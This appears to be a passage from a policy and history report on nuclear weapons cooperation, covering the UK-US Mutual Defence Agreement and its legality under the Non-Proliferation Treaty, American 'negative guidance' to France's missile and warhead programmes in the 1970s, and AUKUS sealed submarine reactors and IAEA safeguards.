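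The American use of this plutonium became sensitive because some of it came from British power stations. The agreement allowed the United States to put civil plutonium into weapons, but in 1964 the United States promised not to. The promise did not cover plutonium from military reactors, and some of the Barter C plutonium went into American warheads. The Ministry of Defence's *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme*, a shorter summary of the same research, is misleading on this point because it reports an American assurance that no British plutonium sent since 1964 had gone into weapons, without limiting the assurance to civil plutonium.

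The defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, told Parliament in 2001 that Britain had made no formal exchange of plutonium for enriched uranium since 1980 (Hansard, 2001), but other shipments have continued. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ongoing transfers of weapon materials* (2016) reports 23 flights carrying military nuclear material between Britain and the United States in five years. The British government would not say what the material was, but the panel thinks it was most likely enriched uranium from the United States.

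### The case for sharing designs with a capable partner

A partner that already makes weapons can give something back, and Britain contributed both plutonium and skill. In April 2003 Los Alamos announced that it had made the first American plutonium core for a warhead in 14 years. Britain had kept up this work while the United States let it lapse, and Chamberlain and colleagues report that Aldermaston's experience had apparently helped Los Alamos considerably as it prepared.

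Sharing also gives each side expert critics. Very few people are allowed to know how a warhead works, so a laboratory has hardly anyone outside it who can check its reasoning. Joe Pitt-Rashid, a strategy director at the Ministry of Defence, told the House of Lords International Agreements Committee that separate scientific communities can bring fresh perspectives to each other's problems, and that the Americans "get huge value from that" (*Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement*, 2024). Outside criticism became more useful after both countries stopped nuclear testing in the early 1990s, because neither could settle doubts about a warhead by exploding one anymore. A British government memorandum, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *Amendment to the 1958 US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (2004), describes how British research on keeping warheads reliable without tests uses American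 data and facilities.

This benefit depends on the two groups thinking independently. If Britain adopted American designs and computer codes wholesale, its scientists would tend to repeat the Americans' mistakes and would be poor at catching them. The Americans seem to have understood that they needed a partner with its own expertise. According to Arnold, they agreed to share in 1958 on the understanding, which is not written into the treaty, that Britain would keep funding its own research and would lose access if it stopped.

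The simplest argument for the exchange, at least for the recipient, is that it saves money. Pitt-Rashid was certain that the agreement had saved Britain "a lot of money over the decades" but could not give a figure. He accepted that more material and equipment flows into Britain than out. When a peer suggested that the Americans were on balance subsidising the British programme, he agreed that this was "the net effect".

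The United States has political reasons for accepting an unequal exchange. When President George W. Bush asked Congress to extend the agreement in 2004, he said that Britain had committed its nuclear forces to NATO and that helping to keep them credible was therefore in America's interest. BASIC disputes that the arrangement benefits both countries. Outsiders can't easily judge, because most of the evidence for its value comes from the governments and laboratories that run it, and they keep the details secret. Pitt-Rashid's admission is stronger evidence than most of their praise, because he had at first resisted the point.

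### What the supplier cannot take back

The main risk for the supplier is that it cannot undo the transfer of a design. The 1958 agreement does not require the return of information. Either government can stop sending more, and after the first ten years either could end Article II by giving notice, but British scientists would still know what they had learned, and Britain would still have the warheads built with that knowledge.

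Old weapon designs remain dangerous, even those that Britain and the United States would no longer bother to make. The Ministry of Defence said in 2000 that it had to be careful about declassifying its early records, because technical information from the first years of a nuclear programme is especially useful to a country trying to build a simple bomb. Each country therefore has to trust the other's security for decades, including under future governments.

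The United States chose a partner that already had its own nuclear weapons, but that did not protect against leaks. Sharing put American secrets in a second set of laboratories, in the country that had employed Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union.

### Does the agreement break the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

Critics have made two legal objections. The older one is based on Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans the transfer of nuclear weapons. At the treaty's 1995 review conference, Mexico and several other countries questioned whether nuclear states were observing this ban among themselves. A draft committee report mentioned practices that "may have resulted in transfer of nuclear weapons" against the spirit of the article, but the conference never adopted the report. BASIC argued in 2004 that the agreement with Britain spreads weapons information, technology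 and materials, which is exactly what the treaty set out to prevent.

The British government answers that components, materials and knowledge are not weapons. Hoon told Parliament that the transfers "do not involve nuclear weapons or devices" and so do not contravene the treaty (Hansard, 2001). The treaty's wording supports him, since the article's separate ban on assistance does not cover help to a state that already has nuclear weapons.

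Even lawyers working for the critics largely accepted that Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably does not forbid the cooperation. Rabinder Singh and Christine Chinkin explained why in a legal opinion for BASIC and two other campaigning groups in July 2004, which the Acronym Institute published as *Mutual Defence Agreement and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. They based their case on Article VI, which commits every party to pursue negotiations in good faith on nuclear disarmament. Lord Archer of Sandwell had raised the same commitment in the Lords a month earlier (Hansard, 2004).

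The agreement is ten years older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Singh and Chinkin argued that each renewal counts as a new treaty, so its 1958 date did not exempt Britain from Article VI. They cited the International Court of Justice's 1996 advice that states must bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion as well as hold them, and the nuclear states' "unequivocal undertaking" in 2000 to eliminate their arsenals. The agreement, by contrast, provides for material to improve Britain's ability to design and make weapons. They concluded it was "strongly arguable" that renewing the agreement would breach the treaty.

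Pitt-Rashid replied for the government in 2024 that the agreement predates the treaty, that Britain has always regarded the two as consistent, and that it remains committed to negotiating in good faith. He did not address the argument that a renewal is a new treaty.

The Article VI objection is better than the first, but it does not show that American help is itself a breach. The article sets no deadline and does not forbid a state to maintain or improve its weapons in the meantime. If improving them does show bad faith, Britain would be equally at fault for designing its warheads alone. The objection is then to Britain having nuclear weapons at all, and American help is only evidence for it. Hood (2026), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot*, reaches a similar conclusion about the stationing of American bombs with allies that have none of their own. Hood finds the ban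 on transfers too ambiguous to decide whether this is legal and thinks Article VI offers a better basis for a challenge.

No court has ruled on the agreement. The Marshall Islands sued Britain at the International Court of Justice for failing to pursue disarmament, but in 2016 the court dismissed the case on a preliminary point, without deciding what Article VI requires.

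## How the United States guided France without handing over designs

The United States gave Britain American designs, but it helped France by commenting on French ones. In 1960 American officials told France that it did not qualify for help with its weapons. Ten years later the Nixon administration wanted to help anyway and looked for a way that the law might not cover. The episode is unusually well documented because William Burr's 2011 collection contains more than fifty declassified American papers about it.

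### Missile help, 1970–73

France made the first approach in January 1970, when it asked the Pentagon directly for technical help with ballistic missiles, according to the Wilson Center's *French Nuclear History*, an online collection that includes Burr's documents. The following month Nixon told President Pompidou that their countries should find ways to cooperate, even though France wanted to keep its independence from NATO.

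The White House took another year to decide how much help to give. Nixon's order of March 1971, summarised in the Wilson Center's *National Security Decision Memorandum 103, 'Military Cooperation with France'* (1971), let France import more powerful computers. It also allowed limited help with missiles, provided the help did not endanger American security or "provide France with a distinct new capability". Within ten days someone had leaked the offer to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Sonnenfeldt reported in *Memorandum from Helmut Sonnenfeldt to Henry A. Kissinger* (1971) that the State Department had not yet told the French.

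In November 1971 John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, and Jean Blancard, the French armaments chief, agreed that the Americans would help only with missiles that France already had. Each country would have a single point of contact, engineers from private industry would not take part, and Foster would only answer French questions. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973) records Blancard describing the arrangement to Kissinger two years later and recalling that Foster had once refused to answer because the French were going beyond the agreement.

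Much of the work was fixing problems with French equipment. French gyroscopes drifted, so a submarine's crew might have to surface and look at the stars to find their position. Gas tanks were corroding, and the French also worried about launching a missile by accident. In March 1973 Kissinger expanded the help to include information on Soviet missile defences and assistance in protecting missiles against nuclear explosions.

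Foster soon found it hard to tell an improved missile from a new one. In a memorandum filed with Sonnenfeldt's papers, he described telling Blancard in May 1973 that the French questions had become open-ended and seemed to come from specialists exploring every possible improvement before their government had decided what its missiles were for. Foster feared that France would be "trapped by technologists" into building things it did not need. Blancard replied that France had kept strictly to the agreement and proposed drawing a clearer boundary at a missile planned for the mid-1980s.

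### What France asked for in 1973

Nixon went further at a summit in Reykjavik on 1 June 1973. He offered Pompidou help with France's nuclear programme and said the offer carried no "political price", according to the Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976*, part of the State Department's published record of American foreign policy.

Robert Galley, the French armed forces minister, came to the White House in secret eight weeks later. He said only five people in France knew about the visit, including his wife. He expected France, working alone, to reach the Americans' 1969 level in 1982. He asked the Americans to help bring French technology up to the standard of Poseidon, then the newest American submarine missile, within a year and a half. France would build the missiles itself. It also wanted help with the warheads.

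France then submitted a written list of requests. William Hyland, of the National Security Council staff, warned Kissinger that agreeing even in principle to discuss warhead design meant "crossing a line" observed in all earlier cooperation. If the Americans met every request, they might help France more than they helped Britain.

### How negative guidance was meant to work

Galley suggested at the White House that the Americans might give "guidelines" instead of technology. Kissinger developed the idea on 31 August at San Clemente, Nixon's house in California. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that day, he compares it to a seminar in which the French would set out three possibilities and the Americans would tell them which were wrong or too complicated.

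The French would do their own research until they had several approaches and could not tell which to pursue. They would then describe these to an American who knew how similar work had turned out in the United States. Galley was willing to show all of France's atomic data for this purpose. The American would say that an approach was a dead end, without providing a drawing or explaining what the United States had done instead. The French would drop that approach, spend their money on the others and return with their next question.

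Such answers can convey a lot, because an American who rules out two of three approaches shows the French which one to pursue without recommending it. But the French had to think of the approaches themselves, and they needed enough skill to make the remaining one work. A country with no weapons programme would have had no approaches to ask about. Galley made a similar point when he said that France would not be asking how to design a warhead if it had never designed one.

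Advice about warheads was also fairly easy to hide. Galley planned to present it to French scientists as conclusions from that year's nuclear tests. Blancard explained that when a technician offered three ways of doing something, the senior man who knew the secret could choose one. Missile advice was harder to disguise, and Galley suggested telling people that France had a good intelligence service.

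### Why officials thought it was legal

At a meeting with Galley on 24 September 1973, James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, read out the passage of the law that requires a presidential finding before anyone shares Restricted Data. Nixon had made no such finding for French warheads. Schlesinger nonetheless thought the Americans could "probably" give negative guidance without raising the legal issue, though he called it "a delicate matter". Scowcroft (1973) sent Kissinger the record of the meeting in *Memorandum From the President’s Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*.

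The reasoning seems to have been that the Atomic Energy Act controls the communication of American data, and that an American who called a French design a mistake was not handing over an American one. This argument is weak, because Restricted Data includes information about designing weapons in whatever form it comes, and a "no" is valuable because the person giving it has seen secret American results. Scowcroft reported that the Pentagon was worried about going ahead without a formal presidential finding.

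Schlesinger was less troubled by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He found its constraints "obscure" and thought the most likely problem was embarrassment if France conducted another atmospheric test after receiving American advice.

Kissinger told Galley that France was in theory as eligible for assistance as Britain, so Nixon could have taken the lawful route of making the finding and sending an agreement to Congress. But Kissinger expected "massive opposition" from American officials and a campaign in the newspapers. At San Clemente he said it would be better to stay within limits that did not require going to Congress, because "this is a bad year". The administration chose negative guidance at least as much to avoid Congress as to protect American designs.

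The Pentagon drew up controls for the whole programme. It would keep a single complete file, in one general's office. An American officer would attend every exchange meeting in France to make sure that it stayed within the authorised limits. The French could receive nothing classified above Confidential, the lowest of the three American secrecy grades, except information on Soviet missile defences. Foster would deal with warheads personally. These controls suit documents and formal meetings better than spoken opinions, which carry no classification marking. Galley promised that France would leave "no written trace" of the help it received.

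### Kissinger's use of help as leverage

In private, Kissinger was less generous than Nixon had been in Reykjavik. On 9 August he told Schlesinger that he wanted something that would make Galley "drool", but would give him only something to study for a while, according to the Ford Library's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973). On 17 August he called the plan "a totally cynical exercise". The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that day records his proposal to offer only "tidbits" and to use the French to break up the unity of the European allies, who were giving him trouble.

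He also had other motives. He thought that if France was going to have a deterrent, it should be a good one, and he feared that a failed programme might bring a neutralist government to power. Foster said that however careful he was when he gave the French tidbits, they later turned whatever he told them into an "implied commitment".

The French wanted to meet on 10 October 1973 to discuss only warheads, but the Americans postponed the meeting until after the 18th. By then Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel, and France and the United States were soon quarrelling over the war and over oil. Kissinger later said that he had been ready to proceed in December but could not while the French foreign minister, Michel Jobert, kept criticising the United States. The prospect of nuclear help had evidently not been enough to stop Jobert's criticism. In March 1974 the Pentagon planned to hold off on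 new initiatives and to freeze or slow existing work.

It is therefore uncertain how much negative guidance on warheads the French received. The two governments agreed on the method in 1973, but the papers from that autumn record a postponement and no session at which Foster gave the advice. But Kissinger told the next French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, that negative guidance had been "an important aspect of what we were doing". Giscard mentioned the technique in his memoirs, as Tertrais notes in WMD Junction.

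### Ford's limits, 1974–75

Giscard asked President Ford to resume the cooperation when they met in Martinique in December 1974, and Ford agreed. Soon afterwards Kissinger told Ford that guidance on warheads was difficult and that they could leave it until last, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* from early 1975. This time Ford and Kissinger wanted something in return, and Ford suggested French help on energy. In February Kissinger told Schlesinger that they should "dribble this out" to look forthcoming while keeping "control and leverage". Schlesinger agreed to spread the cooperation over at least a year.

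The French sent another long list, which included warhead design and the testing of French devices in Nevada. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger advised Ford in June 1975 that both would require a formal programme approved by Congress, and recommended leaving them out.

Ford's order of 23 June, *Memorandum From President Ford to Secretary of Defense Schlesinger*, followed this advice but was generous about missiles. It allowed help with the next generation of French missiles, which the 1971 agreement had excluded. Officials could share information classified up to Secret, one grade higher than in 1973, as long as none of it was Restricted Data. They could help France put several warheads on a missile aimed at one target, but could not help with MIRVs, which send each warhead to a different target. The White House would approve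 every agenda in advance and receive a record of every meeting. Ford also allowed the Pentagon to share basic knowledge of how materials behave, in fields "related to nuclear weapons design", which came close to the subject he had just ruled out.

A second order the same month offered help with underground testing, partly to persuade France to stop testing in the atmosphere. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 299*, Kissinger told officials to inform the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy about this programme and assure it that no Restricted Data would be transferred, but nobody asked for the committee's consent.

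In August, Giscard complained to Ford and Kissinger about the slow pace and asked for negative guidance on submarines and MIRVs. Kissinger admitted there had been "footdragging".

In November 1975 the Americans refused to help the French with one part of a warhead's design. Sonnenfeldt told a French official named Conze that he had no authority to do so because such help conflicted with the Atomic Energy Act (Wilson Center, *Memorandum of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze*, 1975). Two years earlier, Foster had been due to give negative guidance on much the same part. Either the French were now asking for more than criticism of their own ideas, or the Americans had become less confident that criticism was legal.

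### A test result that was hard to keep secret

Events that same autumn showed how difficult it was to control simple answers. Before it had permission to test them, the Pentagon had accepted some French samples, materials and components for the vehicles that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. Ford's June order then banned such tests in Nevada. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Schlesinger to President Ford*, Schlesinger argued that Ford should reconsider the ban because the work involved no Restricted Data and the Americans already did it for Britain. He thought a leak was unlikely because the agency running the test often handled objects of unexplained origin, and few of its staff would know that these were French.

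An American underground explosion planned for October offered a chance to test the samples that would not come again for four or five years. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt recommended testing them without telling the French. They acknowledged that France needed only "a simple confirmation" that the materials were acceptable, so it would be "extremely difficult" to stop an overenthusiastic Pentagon employee from passing it on. They still called the risk very small, because the public was unlikely to find out even if that happened.

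Kissinger approved the materials test on condition that no information about it reached the French. But by May 1976, Ford intended to tell Giscard about it himself.

Lodal and Sonnenfeldt were judging the risk of a scandal. Their admission is more worrying for a supplier that cares about what the recipient learns, because people close to the programme did not trust its rules to prevent even a one-word disclosure. An inspector can notice a missing drawing or an unexplained shipment, but an approving remark over dinner leaves no physical evidence, and neither the Pentagon's file nor its monitor would have recorded it.

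### The argument over legality

In his 1989 *Foreign Policy* article "The Covert French Connection", Ullman argued that the cooperation "almost certainly has violated U.S. law". He read the 1958 amendment as limiting nuclear cooperation, by implication, to Britain. But he conceded, the Los Angeles Times reported, that much of the technology was unclassified and that the exchanges had for the most part "steered away from the actual design of nuclear weapons".

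The Bush administration confirmed the cooperation and said it had been "entirely consistent" with the Act. It traced the exchanges to the 1961 agreement on training and planning, which it said the two countries had suspended in 1966, resumed in 1972 and expanded in 1985. It also rejected the word "covert", arguing that both governments knew about the cooperation and no intelligence operation was involved. This defence is odd because Kissinger and Galley had hidden the programme from their own ambassadors.

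Neither legal argument is quite right. The 1958 amendment did not name Britain, so helping France was not unlawful merely because France was not Britain. The administration's answer is stronger on missiles than on warheads. The 1961 agreement dealt with the operation of delivery systems, and missile technology without Restricted Data lay largely outside the Act. But the agreement did not cover advice on building French warheads. If American officials gave such advice in the 1970s, its legality depended on the claim that criticising a design communicates no data.

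### How much the help mattered to French forces

French and American officials thought the help saved time. Blancard called the early missile information "extremely useful". Galley hoped France would have weapons by 1978 or 1979 that it would otherwise get in 1984. Giscard told Ford that American help would save money and time but "will not change our program". In the 1976 *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Rumsfeld to President Ford*, Rumsfeld estimated the saving at up to three to five years and accepted that France could eventually develop the technology alone.

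Historians disagree about how much the United States helped France with its warheads. History News Network, summarising Ullman, says that negative guidance helped the French perfect them. Tertrais argues that, as far as is publicly known, Washington never supplied a design or anything else that France could not have developed by itself. He also argues that France remained more independent than Britain in its technology, industry and operations.

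Outside help may have achieved little in the early years. *Unfit for purpose*, Pelopidas and Philippe's 2020 reassessment of French forces before 1974, concludes that the first generation lacked technical credibility despite such help, and that several French officials knew it, as did France's allies and adversaries. France's first nuclear bomber, the Mirage IV, contained important American and British equipment but could reach Moscow only by a northern route, on a one-way mission.

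Foster's list of faults in French missiles supports their view, as does his remark to Kissinger in August 1973 that France had "the worst nuclear program in the world". He was speaking privately to colleagues, though, and may have been exaggerating. The study stops in 1974, before Ford expanded the missile help, so it cannot show whether American advice improved the missiles France deployed in the 1980s. The best available figure for that period is Rumsfeld's estimate, which was only a forecast.

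### Choosing advice over designs

Guidance is safer than a design for a supplier worried about leaks. A spy in a French laboratory could steal the design of an improved French warhead but not of an American one. Rumsfeld worried that Communists might enter a French government and endanger whatever the Americans had transferred. A few spoken opinions would have left them less to find than drawings. Guidance is also easier to deny. Galley told Kissinger that if the story came out, Pompidou would say that no agreement existed. Denial became harder as the meetings grew. By 1975 the French wanted a cover story for the missile talks, and Lodal and Sonnenfeldt could only suggest calling them discussions of tactical missiles, which they admitted was "a very thin disguise".

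The same secrecy made it hard for anyone to judge whether the programme was worth continuing. Britain's agreement went through Congress, which could ask what the United States was getting in return. With France, a handful of officials set the limits, judged their own compliance and chose how much to tell the committee responsible. Rumsfeld sought a wider review in 1976, partly because he thought withholding help might do more to draw France towards NATO. Kissinger dismissed his memorandum as "a cover-your-ass operation". Ford said his decision had been right, but he let the review begin. In November Rumsfeld pointed out that it was still unfinished, and the Office of the Historian later found no final version.

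## How AUKUS supplies sealed submarine reactors

Australia is to receive working submarine reactors with the fuel welded inside, while the United Kingdom and the United States keep the knowledge of how to make that fuel to themselves. The three countries signed the published treaty that sets these terms, the *Agreement among the Government of Australia, the Government of the United Kingdom*, in August 2024. It goes further than American help with France's warheads, which consisted of secret opinions and no hardware. Australia still has to learn to run the reactors safely for decades, and international inspectors have to account for fuel they cannot see.

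### What the suppliers weld shut

Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Most power stations use uranium enriched to about 5 per cent. American and British submarines use uranium enriched to above 90 per cent, which lets a small reactor run for decades without refuelling. Uranium of that grade can also be used in a bomb, so supplying these reactors to Australia means giving weapon-usable material to a country that has promised never to build nuclear arms.

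Under Article IV and an annex, the United States and Britain may sell Australia this fuel only inside "complete, welded Power Units". A power unit is the part of the plant where the chain reaction takes place. The suppliers may also transfer spare parts and the surrounding control, cooling, steam and electrical systems, which are outside the definition. The annex caps the fuel at what the planned submarines need, so Australia cannot build a reserve. Fuel of this grade has no commercial market, and Britain and the United States will decide between themselves what Australia pays for it.

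Article VI adds legal limits to the physical one. Australia may not enrich uranium, make nuclear fuel or reprocess spent fuel (dissolve it to recover the uranium and plutonium) for its submarines. It may not use submarine fuel from any source other than the United States and the United Kingdom unless all three governments agree otherwise in writing. It also may not enrich or reprocess anything it receives, or alter nuclear material in any other way without written consent from both suppliers.

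The three governments also agreed not to exchange information important to building or running plants that enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or make heavy water, which some reactors need to produce plutonium from natural uranium. The suppliers will enrich the uranium and make the fuel themselves, without explaining how. Britain got much better terms in 1958, when the United States agreed to sell it a reactor and teach it to build them.

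The ban on enrichment covers only submarine fuel and the material that Australia receives under the treaty, so it would not stop Australia from enriching its own uranium for power stations.

### How far the weld prevents diversion

Diversion means secretly using nuclear material for weapons. To divert submarine fuel, an Australian government would have to take a vessel out of service, cut through the hull and the power unit, and lift out fuel that had become intensely radioactive. It would then need a shielded chemical plant to dissolve the fuel and recover the uranium. In a 2025 statement to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), delivered by the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, the three partners said this last step would require facilities "that Australia does not have and will not seek".

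The weld is a real obstacle, and other governments would probably notice a missing submarine. But the suppliers will already have enriched the uranium, a step that usually takes a would-be nuclear state years and a large plant. One reactor probably holds enough uranium for several weapons, and a chemical plant to recover it would be much smaller than an enrichment plant and easier to hide.

The protection must also continue after the submarine is retired. Australia must store and dispose of the spent fuel itself. That fuel will still be highly enriched, and it will become easier to handle as its radioactivity fades over the following decades. The treaty requires all three governments to approve any storage site in advance, and this rule continues after the treaty expires in 2075.

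### What Australian crews and shipyards have to learn

A navy needs to know how to operate and maintain a reactor even if it arrives sealed. Crews must start the reactor, shut it down, keep it cool, monitor radiation and deal with emergencies far from port. Shipyards must maintain the pumps, pipes and steam systems, and in South Australia they will also have to fit a British reactor into a hull.

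Article III lets the suppliers share information needed for the design, manufacture, operation, maintenance and disposal of propulsion plants. They could lawfully teach Australia a good deal about how to design a reactor. No clause forbids this, though one forbids it for enrichment, so how much they share depends on what they think Australia needs to know.

The training has begun. In June 2026 the partners told the IAEA's board that Australians were working inside the British and American navies and with both countries' submarine industries (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 11*, 2026). Australians had also helped maintain visiting submarines at HMAS Stirling, a naval base in Western Australia, most recently a British one in March. According to the same statement, Australia set up a regulator for naval reactor safety in 2025.

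American and British submarines will rotate through Stirling from 2027. The Pentagon has chosen USS Colorado as the first (Ceder, 2026, *Pentagon announces first US submarine joining Submarine Rotational Force-West*). The submarines will stay under their own navies' command, so Australians can practise on them before Australia owns a reactor.

Even simple industrial work takes a long time to approve. In November 2026 the Australian company VEEM won its first orders for cast parts for American submarines, worth about A$0.8 million, after more than a year of audits and qualification (Bahtic, 2026, *Australian firm to supply components for US Navy Virginia-class subs*).

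By the 2040s Australia will have many more people who understand reactors. This poses only a modest proliferation risk, because running a reactor doesn't teach people how to enrich uranium or design a warhead.

### How inspectors can account for fuel they cannot examine

IAEA inspectors normally check a country's declarations by counting, weighing and sampling its nuclear material. The amount, composition and layout of a submarine reactor's fuel could reveal how powerful the reactor is and how long it can run. The United States and Britain have kept such details from almost everyone for seventy years.

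The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans weapons but not other military uses of nuclear material. Article 14 of Australia's safeguards agreement with the IAEA therefore lets Australia withdraw material from normal inspection for a permitted military use such as propulsion. Australia must first agree with the agency on when inspection stops and resumes, and must keep it informed of the material's total quantity and composition. But Article 14 does not entitle the agency to approve the military activity or see classified information about it. This conflict between secrecy and inspection existed long before AUKUS, but no country had yet used such a provision for a submarine.

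The 2024 agreement sharpens the conflict between secrecy and IAEA oversight. Under Article VII.F, the three governments must protect propulsion information from disclosure to the IAEA, which they define to include information on the testing, operation and repair of the reactor and even its support facilities on shore. The same paragraph requires them to ensure that Australia can give the agency the "other information and access" it needs. The treaty does not settle what happens if the agency needs something classified. The governments must work out written procedures before they give the agency any information.

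Australia must also consult its suppliers while it negotiates its arrangement with the IAEA. It may not conclude the arrangement until all three governments agree that it protects their secrets, meets the highest non-proliferation standard and does not unduly hamper the use of the submarines. In effect, the suppliers can veto the terms of the IAEA's inspections.

Because each power unit is welded shut, inspectors may be able to treat it as a single object, confirming its identity and checking from time to time that nobody has opened it, without measuring the fuel inside. They would still need some assurance about what the unit contained when it arrived, and they could not visit a submarine on patrol.

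The negotiators are working on these stages. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), a report by its director general, Rafael Grossi, says that the topics under discussion that November included how Australia would give notice of material, how the agency would verify it before it came under the arrangement, how long the arrangement would last, and when normal safeguards would apply again. Verification before delivery looks especially hard for a used American submarine, because its fuel was loaded years earlier as American military property, which the agency does not inspect. Unless the United States allows some kind of measurement from outside, the agency may have to accept an American figure.

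The partners promise that the agency will be able to confirm that Australia has not diverted declared material, misused declared facilities or hidden any nuclear activity. The promise about hidden activity is the easiest to believe. Australia has no enrichment or reprocessing industry that could hide a secret plant, and the agency already visits sites and takes environmental samples, which can reveal traces of nuclear work. If inspectors can show that Australia has no way to process the fuel, they have less need to look inside the reactor. This would be harder to show in a country that already had enrichment or reprocessing plants.

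Australia formally asked to start negotiations in March 2023, according to the IAEA (2024). In June 2026, the two sides were still discussing basic questions such as how to define the "material balance area", the zone within which inspectors track what enters and leaves. They had not reached agreement by September.

Under Article VII.B, no nuclear material, including the fuel inside a used submarine, may move to Australia until the arrangement under negotiation is in place. The visiting submarines can come in 2027 without the arrangement because their fuel remains British or American.

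### China's objections and the precedent for other countries

China wants the three AUKUS governments to stop their submarine cooperation until all IAEA members agree on safeguards. *因AUKUS核潜艇计划，美澳吵起来了* (2026), a report in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, repeated the demand in November. China also keeps putting AUKUS on the agenda of the IAEA's board, where it has questioned whether the transfers comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

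On 10 September 2026, Britain's representative, Sonia Farrey, rejected the charge of illegality on behalf of the three partners (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, 2026). She argued that the treaty allows transfers of uranium at any level of enrichment if they are not for weapons and meet safeguards obligations, and that its drafters had foreseen naval reactors. She added that every member state has the right to negotiate safeguards with the agency in confidence. China had also suggested that the partners would bypass the board. Farrey called this "categorically false" because the finished arrangement will go to the board "for appropriate action".

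The partners have the better legal argument. China's demand would also let any single member block the submarines indefinitely, including China, which AUKUS exists largely to counter. But "appropriate action" could mean either a vote to approve the arrangement or only a chance to take note of it. The difference matters to other governments because they will see the terms only after Australia and the agency have settled them, and those terms may become the model for the next country.

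Like China, the European Union has raised concerns about AUKUS, telling the IAEA board in June 2026 that the pact's implications for proliferation needed full consideration, in the *EU Statement on Agenda Item 11* (2026) from its diplomatic service, the EEAS. *IAEA chief* (2021), from the Pacific news agency PINA, reported that Grossi acknowledged in October 2021 that AUKUS could set a precedent for other countries seeking nuclear submarines.

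An independent critique published by InDepthNews warns that AUKUS and Brazil's submarine project, which Brazil is also discussing confidentially with the IAEA, could encourage South Korea and Japan to follow. Each new programme would take more nuclear material out of normal inspection. The danger depends less on Australia's intentions than on which countries use the exemption next. Japan has enrichment and reprocessing plants and Brazil enriches uranium, so neither would need a sealed reactor from a foreign supplier. The limits that make the Australian case fairly reassuring would therefore not automatically apply.

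South Korea is already following Australia. In October 2025 President Trump announced that Seoul would build nuclear submarines, and in May 2026 Seoul unveiled a project to launch the first in the mid-2030s. Yonhap's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026) reports that the United States has consented to fuel enriched to less than 20 per cent. That fuel is much less useful for a bomb than Australia's. But Seoul plans to develop and build the submarines at home and procure the small reactors itself, which could leave it with more nuclear knowledge than Australia will get.

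South Korea's interest in nuclear submarines predates AUKUS by decades, but AUKUS made it harder for Washington to argue that such help was reserved for Britain. The partners said in 2023 that they wanted to set "the strongest precedent" for acquiring these vessels, but they cannot make the next supplier and recipient use sealed reactors.

### The delivery plan at the end of 2026

Australia plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones. The first ones will be secondhand Virginia-class submarines from the United States. The rest will belong to a new class, SSN-AUKUS, which Britain and Australia will each build to a British design with American technology.

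| Planned date | Step | Source of the reactors |
|---|---|---|
| From 2027 | American and British submarines operate from Western Australia in rotation | Remain with the visiting navies |
| From 2032 | Australia buys three used Virginia-class submarines | United States |
| Early 2040s | Australia receives its first home-built SSN-AUKUS | Britain |

Australia had planned to buy two used Virginia-class submarines and one new one, with sales in 2032, 2035 and 2038. In May 2026 the plan changed to used submarines only, according to Defense Daily's *Australia Will Only Buy Used Virginia SSNs For AUKUS*. Richard Marles, the Australian defence minister, explained that the earlier plan would have left the navy operating four kinds of submarine at once, according to Kent (2026), in *U.S. Commits to Sale of 3 In-Service Virginia Nuclear Subs to Australia*. The Parliament of Australia's *AUKUS treaty*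 notes that the 2024 agreement allows up to five American submarines. Used submarines have less reactor life left, so Australia has less time to spare if its own submarine construction runs late.

Australia has committed A$368 billion (about US$243 billion) over three decades, including billions for British and American production. In 2023 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that the submarines Australia is buying from the United States would cost US$3 billion each, according to Defense Daily's *CBO Values U.S. Sub Sales To Australia At $3 Billion Each*. At that price, three would cost less than 4 per cent of the total. Most of the money must therefore pay for building submarines in Australia, and for the bases, yards and people to support them.

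The British and Australian defence ministers signed the Geelong Treaty on 26 July 2025. It organises the joint programme that will use the reactors, which the 2024 agreement gives Britain legal authority to transfer. The treaty is meant to last fifty years and covers the design, construction, operation, maintenance and disposal of SSN-AUKUS, along with the workforce and infrastructure that Australia needs. The partners informed the IAEA's board of the treaty that September in *Agenda item 13* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2025).

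The Pentagon finished a review of AUKUS in December 2025 and decided to go ahead with the plan, but the Congressional Research Service found little sign that anyone had examined the alternatives, according to Defense Daily's *CRS Report Says 'Little Indication' Alternatives To AUKUS Were Examined*.

The main doubt is whether the United States can spare the submarines. Its navy ordered two Virginia-class submarines a year from 2011 to 2024 but only one in 2025, and a new one costs about $5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Virginia-Class Submarine Program and AUKUS Submarine (Pillar 1) Project* (2026). Writing for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, 欧 (2026) reports in *美国会报告：对澳出售核潜艇有损美自身力量* that the navy has 24 of them in service and that shipyards are not delivering the planned two a year.

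In November 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) warned that selling submarines to Australia could leave the American navy with fewer attack submarines until 2060. "They are wrong," Marles replied, arguing that American production was increasing. Reuters' *Australia Criticizes US Congressional Budget Office Over AUKUS Comments* (2026) reports both positions. Faster production would help, but it does not by itself refute the CBO, because the American navy would otherwise have kept each submarine sold to Australia, and the yards are starting from a shortfall.

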